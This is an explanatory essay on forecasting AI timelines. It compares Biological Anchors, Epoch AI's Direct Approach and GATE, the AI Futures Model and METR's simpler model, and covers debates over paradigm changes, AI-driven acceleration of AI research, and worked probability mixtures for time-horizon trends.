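The forecaster should also check whether the inputs changed. If capability and training compute speed up together, the new pace depends on whether developers can keep increasing compute. The known growth of training compute did not speed up in 2024, so the faster capability growth that year more likely came from a better method, better data or compute that the training figure leaves out. *METR Time Horizons* argued that growth in reinforcement learning caused the fast pace, and that this growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once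 reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute spending. A forecaster who accepts this explanation should track that share, because it would signal a slowdown before the time horizons did.

AI's contribution to research is a newer input that is harder to observe. If it caused most of Anthropic's recent acceleration, as METR thinks, the faster pace is more likely to continue. But in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outside forecasters cannot check the attribution. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and the assessment covers only one developer.

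## Building paradigm changes into AI timeline models

A timeline model uses assumptions about compute, algorithms and capability to estimate when AI will reach a given level. That level is often artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can do most valuable work at least as well as people. Most of these models divide the growth in effective compute still needed to reach the target by the yearly growth of effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. A paradigm change can alter either the growth needed or the yearly growth. A modeller can give the change a parameter, widen the uncertainty to allow for it, or leave it out.

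### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra built the best-known early model in 2020 for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. GPT-3 had just taken about 10²³ FLOP to train, but nobody knew how much AGI would take. Cotra made several estimates from biology, such as the computation in a human brain or in all the animal brains in evolutionary history, and combined them in a weighted average. Cotra then projected spending, chip prices and algorithmic progress to estimate when developers could afford that much computation. The model gave a 10% chance of transformative AI (AI that changes the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did) by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to *Biological Anchors*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten.

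Cotra's model extends its trends for up to 80 years. It allows for surprises mainly in how much compute is needed, since its biological estimates of that amount differ by many powers of ten. Cotra also considered the chance of a breakthrough that would make an otherwise impossible training run feasible. But the model used single values for important growth rates, and Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research objected that this made it overconfident.

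The growth rates turned out to matter most. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective on the same blog, covers both Cotra's model and a 2023 extension by Tom Davidson, who moved the median from 2053 to 2043 by including AI's help with research. Both models assumed that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year. Later data from Epoch AI indicated 10.7-fold growth. A trillion-fold increase, roughly what the model requires, takes 22 years at the first rate and 12 at the second. When John Crox put the newer rates into Davidson's model in 2025, its estimate moved to 2030.

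Most of the error came from the rate of algorithmic progress, which Cotra put at 30% a year and Epoch AI at 200%. Correcting this rate alone shortens the 22 years to 13. Cotra started from a 2020 study of image classifiers, in which the compute needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months. Cotra then assumed slower progress towards transformative AI, because researchers could not optimise for it directly.

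A gain of 200% a year is a tripling, close to the 2.7-fold yearly gain that Ho and colleagues estimated for language models. Their data include the switch from recurrent networks to transformers, which the study of image classifiers did not cover, so part of the error may come from a paradigm change outside that study's dataset.

### Epoch AI's Direct Approach and GATE

Epoch AI's Direct Approach (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2023) bases its compute estimate on a scaling law instead of the brain. If a model's text is indistinguishable from a human expert's over the length of, say, a scientific paper, the model can presumably do the expert's written work. The model's avoidable loss measures how much evidence each token gives a judge that the writer was a machine. If that loss falls to a tenth, the judge needs ten times as much text to reach the same confidence.

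In the Chinchilla scaling law, avoidable loss falls as C^−0.154, where C is training compute. For a model to stay convincing over ten times as much text, its avoidable loss must fall tenfold, which takes 10^(1/0.154), or about three million, times as much compute. If compute grows fivefold a year, that increase takes about nine years. This calculation assumes that the law holds far beyond the training runs used to fit it.

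A new architecture could change the answer a great deal. The switch from recurrent networks to transformers raised the exponent by about a third. Another increase of that size would cut the three million to about 76,000 and the nine years to seven. The Direct Approach includes a general rate of algorithmic progress, which lowers the compute needed by the same factor at every scale, but a larger exponent reduces it by a larger factor at larger scales.

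GATE, which Epoch AI published in 2025, adds a model of the economy. It calculates investment in AI instead of extrapolating it from past trends. As AI automates more tasks, output rises, and the extra output pays for more chips and research. A modeller can therefore test what happens if investment stops paying off. But the modeller still has to assume how much effective compute it takes to automate each further share of tasks. If present methods could not automate some tasks at any scale, the modeller would have to change that assumption by hand.

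### The AI Futures Model and METR's simpler one

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, models how AI might automate its own development. An early milestone in its AI Futures Model is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather dismiss its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. In the original version, the group assumed that this milestone required a particular METR time horizon, and used the time-horizon trend to estimate the effective compute needed to reach it.

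The forecast dates are sensitive to both the doubling time and the required time horizon. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Kokotajlo had shortened the estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to four and cut the required time horizon (at an 80% success rate) from three years to one. At the old doubling time, the lower requirement alone moves the date about nine months earlier.

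By August the group preferred coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies, to time horizon. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) explains that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. The group estimates how fast uplift minus one doubles, since an uplift of one means no help, and extrapolates to the level an Automated Coder would give. Because uplift measures how much AI helps, it will still be usable if a different kind of AI provides the help.

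Thomas Kwa of METR thought the AI Futures Model, with 33 parameters, was too complex and too sensitive to the time-horizon trend. One parameter, for whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last, could move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa's alternative, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), has eight parameters and two equations:

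growth rate of S = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^−β

f = 1 / (1 + e^(−v × ln(CS / E)))

S is the efficiency of AI algorithms, L the number of human researchers, C compute, and f the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the remaining tasks, so when f is 0.9, each of those tasks gets ten times as much human labour. The exponent β makes progress harder as algorithms improve. E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v sets how quickly f rises as effective compute grows.

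The model starts in January 2026 with algorithms improving fivefold a year and f between 0.25 and 0.5. Compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then growth gradually slows to 1.25-fold a year by 2058. The number of researchers doubles every year until 2029 and then grows 10% a year. Kwa's note gives the median date for 99% automation as late 2032 in one place and mid-2032 in another.

A simple extrapolation gives nearly the same date. With middle values for f and v, reaching 99% takes about a two-million-fold increase in effective compute. At the starting rates, effective compute grows 13-fold a year (5 × 2.6), so the increase would take 5.7 years, until autumn 2031. If algorithms improved only half as fast on a logarithmic scale, it would take 8.3 years, and if they stopped improving, about 15. The date therefore depends heavily on algorithms continuing to improve.

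| Model | Trends extended | How far | How a new paradigm enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | Spending, chip prices, algorithms | To 2100 | Mostly as uncertainty about the compute needed |
| Direct Approach | Loss against compute | Far beyond the training runs behind the scaling law | As ordinary algorithmic progress |
| GATE | Returns to investment in chips and algorithms | Up to full automation | Only if the modeller changes the automation curve |
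| AI Futures Model | Compute, researchers, time horizon or uplift | Past automated coding to superintelligence | As a change of pace, or by judgement outside the model |
| METR's simpler model | Compute, researchers, algorithms | Compute growth slows until 2058 | No term of its own |

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) surveyed the field for the research organisation RAND in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. They object that extrapolation assumes continuity and cannot predict breakthroughs or plateaus. They rate compute trends as a highly robust signal, but rate the continuation of scaling laws as medium because a new architecture or training method could break them. They give specific dates a low rating. They also note that nobody has systematically replicated or stress-tested Cotra's and Davidson's models.

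Testing the newer models will be difficult too. Kwa would like to run the simpler model on data from before 2026, but thinks this is probably not feasible because AI automated very little of AI research before 2025. A test on past data could therefore check the trends in compute and algorithms, but not the main effect the model was built to describe, that of AI automating AI research.

### Does a new method void the estimate?

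The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected Cotra's approach altogether. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) begins with an imaginary conversation in 1988 with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who had projected strong AI for around 2010. Yudkowsky argued that the brain's computation shows only how much computation the brain's own method needs. He expected engineers to use a different method, and argued that nobody can work out how much computation it will need before someone invents it.

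Yudkowsky also argued that Cotra's date was too late. If present methods would not succeed until the 2050s, researchers would have three decades to find something better. If a suitable new method had a 3% chance of arriving each year from 2021 and took five years to develop, the chance that it would produce AGI by 2052 would be 56%, even if deep learning never produced it.

Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, replied in a 2021 essay that the model was meant to bound the date of AGI rather than pinpoint it. He argued that Cotra did not need to assume AGI would come from the machine learning of 2020, because if a compute-intensive method would work by a certain date, a more efficient one could only bring that date forward. Yudkowsky answered that if better methods are predictable, a distribution centred on 2050 is a poor upper bound.

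Karnofsky's argument is sound only for new methods that help. The bound fails if compute stops growing, or if AGI turns out to need more computation than the estimates allow. Even a correct bound can be of little use. Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as forecasters' current median, so someone who planned around 2052 would have prepared too slowly.

Yudkowsky was right that Cotra's forecast date was too late, but apparently for a different reason than he gave. The existing approach improved faster than Cotra had assumed. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that no shift of the kind Yudkowsky described had happened by 2026. It counts two bends in AI trends, one in training compute around 2010 and one in time horizons around 2024. The first came before the forecast, and the second was probably too small to explain the error.

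The two sides may also have meant different things by a new method. The transformer works on a different principle from the recurrent network, but its benefit can be expressed as a reduction in compute, so a model like Cotra's can count it as algorithmic progress. Yudkowsky's objection is strongest when a new method does something the old one could not do at any scale. A compute model can represent such a method only by reducing the compute needed to reach its target.

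### Will present methods stall?

Some researchers expect the opposite problem, that progress will slow until someone finds a new idea. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for work on deep learning, argues that models which predict one token after another cannot reach human-level intelligence. According to Sarma and colleagues, he thinks these models lack an internal model of the world, grounding in the senses and the ability to plan. His proposed alternative learns by predicting abstract descriptions of what it observes, without generating every detail. In 2024 he expected human-level AI to take several years, if not a decade, and possibly much longer.

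Steven Byrnes studies how the brain's learning algorithms might inform AI safety. In *Foom & Doom* (2025), Byrnes argues that people can keep learning and work out whole new fields without anyone to imitate, while language models depend heavily on what people have already written. Byrnes expects the missing ability to come from a more brain-like algorithm that may need little compute. In that case, forecasters could learn almost nothing from the trend in training compute about when AI will gain this ability.

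Evidence from 2026 counts against part of LeCun's argument. Systems built on language models now complete software tasks that take people about a working week, which is hard to do without some ability to plan. The plateau that Ge and colleagues projected has also not appeared so far. But the software tasks mostly have checkable answers, so they provide little evidence about grounding in the senses. They are not a clear test of Byrnes's argument either, because a model can complete a long task without learning anything lasting from it.

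Training data could also run short. Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate that developers will use up the available stock of high-quality public text between 2026 and 2032. They also describe a stronger version of the stall argument, in which current systems can neither reach AGI nor invent the architecture that would. METR's finding that AI now speeds up research at Anthropic considerably is evidence against this, though improving an existing method may be much easier than inventing a new one.

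Kwa argues that past trends already include new ideas. Developers have scaled up next-word prediction, training on human feedback, reinforcement learning for agents, and compute used while answering. Kwa suggests that one or two more such dimensions could keep progress going. On this view, a fivefold yearly gain in algorithms is the average result of many inventions, so a forecaster who adds a bonus for the next one is counting it twice.

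This argument explains why Ho and colleagues' hindcast came fairly close even though reasoning models arrived days after its start date. But it holds only if inventions keep coming at the old rate, and that rate depended on growing inputs. With middle values for Kwa's parameters, research output has to grow about 2.8-fold a year for algorithms to keep improving fivefold a year. Growth in compute and researchers supplies only about 2.2-fold. The rest has to come from automation, so even continuing the old trend requires AI to do a growing share of the research.

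In Kwa's description of hitting a wall, growth in compute and researchers slows around 2030, no architectural breakthrough arrives, and developers find nothing new worth spending resources on. Kwa thinks that unless something like this happens or people deliberately slow AI down, any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036. The model's range of dates does not include the chance of hitting a wall, so a forecaster has to add it separately.

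### AI research as a change of slope

AI that speeds up AI research would change the slope of the capability trend, and could do so with or without a new paradigm. The main evidence is METR's November 2026 finding that the pace of Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled since October 2025. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the investigation took 11 weeks and included interviews with about 15 employees. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

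The size of the acceleration depends on the analysis. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold with different treatments of the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4-fold when models from other developers are included. Mowshowitz notes that adding unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, and that the public models alone could fit a one-time jump with no lasting change of pace.

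A doubling of overall progress would mean a much larger speed-up for the researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works this out in stages. Effective compute grows through both training compute and algorithms. If compute keeps its old pace, algorithms have to do all the accelerating, and their growth rate must rise by a factor of

2 + (growth from compute / growth from algorithms).

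If compute keeps growing at its old rate, doubling overall progress requires algorithms to improve 3 times as fast if the two used to contribute equally, and 2.5 times as fast if algorithms contributed twice as much as compute. Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour, so a two- to threefold speed-up takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises this to about ten times to allow for ideas getting harder to find. Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

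Kwa's February model implies that far more labour is needed than in Cotra's calculation, because it gives labour a smaller role, with a middle value for α of about 0.21 instead of 0.5. At that value, a speed-up of 2.5 to 3 times in algorithms would take 75 to 180 times as much labour, so AI would be doing about 99% of research tasks. Even at the highest α in Kwa's range, it would take 14 to 23 times as much. If METR's November estimate is right, either labour matters more than the February model assumed or AI helps in ways the model leaves out, for example by choosing better experiments.

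Forecasters had not expected such a large effect. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. At the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance that AI researchers better than the best human teams would arrive before 2029. In response to METR's estimate, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that such AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027.

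That is a large revision to base on one company's mostly redacted evidence. The same group had been comparing AI 2027, its 2025 scenario of rapid automation, with events. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on quantitative measures was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later raised to 75%. Yet by November the group calculated that the speed-up due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario. The two comparisons measure different things, but following only one would give a forecaster a very different view of where AI stood.

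Reports from Google DeepMind are also mixed. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company saw no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), from The News International, reports that a month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. A timeline model should therefore treat the speed-up as uncertain and allow it to differ between developers.

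Whether the acceleration continues matters more than its present size. Better AI could speed up research further, and Cotra calculates that a naive extrapolation of this feedback reaches superintelligence within a year. But faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so AI's contribution has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding.

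### A mixture of three futures

A forecaster can include such changes of slope by giving each possible future a probability and combining the results. The illustrative example below uses assumed probabilities to estimate when the time horizon will have doubled five times from METR's result of about 40 hours on 20 November 2026, reaching 1,280 hours, or nearly eight working months. At the 131-day doubling time of the trend since 2023, this takes 655 days. The example has three possible futures, and in two of them the pace changes after two and a half doublings.

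| Future | Assumed probability | Days needed | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace doubles halfway | 20% | 491 | March 2028 |
| Pace stays the same | 60% | 655 | September 2028 |
| Pace halves halfway | 20% | 983 | July 2029 |

The mean is 0.2 × 491 + 0.6 × 655 + 0.2 × 983 = 688 days, or October 2028, with a standard deviation of 160 days. The median remains 655 days. Including a speed-up and a slowdown moves the mean a month later, even though the two are equally likely and equally large as multiples.

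This happens because time is distance divided by speed. At the old pace, the second half of the distance takes 328 days. Doubling the pace saves 164 days, while halving it adds 328. Tripling the pace saves 218 days, while cutting it to a third adds 655. A speed-up can save at most the 328 days that remain, but a slowdown can add any number of days.

This is much clearer if we move five percentage points of probability from the unchanged future to one in which progress stops halfway, resumes five years later when a new idea arrives, and then continues at the old pace. The median is still 655 days, but the mean rises to 779 and the standard deviation to 422. A forecaster who reports only the median would give the same date with or without the stall, even though someone planning for late arrival would need to know about it.

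The probabilities are harder to justify than the arithmetic. METR's record shows one fairly clear change of pace in the roughly seven years since 2019. At that rate, the chance of another within 655 days is about 23%, but a single event is a very weak basis for a rate, and AI Impacts' base rates do not cover changes this small. The example uses 40% because AI's help with research could speed progress up and the limits on scaling reinforcement learning could slow it down.

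The components could also come from the survey by Sarma and colleagues, which describes three groups of experts. One group expects present methods to reach AGI by the early 2030s, and another expects targeted new ideas to get there between the mid-2030s and the 2040s. More sceptical researchers think AGI will take a different paradigm and arrive in the 2050s or later. A forecaster could give each view a probability instead of averaging the dates. With equal probabilities, the average would be around 2040, which neither the first group nor the sceptics expect.

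A full model would also let the paradigm change come at any time and have any size, and would add ordinary forecast error to each future. For a forecast of similar length, Farmer and Lafond's formula gave an ordinary error of 0.9 to 1.4 in natural logarithms, or 170 to 265 days at a doubling time of 131 days. Combining this with the 160 days from the three futures would give a standard deviation of 230 to 310 days. The true figure may be somewhat lower, because the hindcasts behind the formula already include some errors from past breaks.

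New measurements can shift the probabilities, but perhaps not soon enough. In the 131 days after the halfway point, the time horizon would grow fourfold if the pace had doubled, twofold if it had not changed and 1.4-fold if it had halved. METR's estimates are often uncertain by a factor of two either way, so a forecaster could not reliably tell these cases apart. If the pace had doubled, only 33 days would remain by then.
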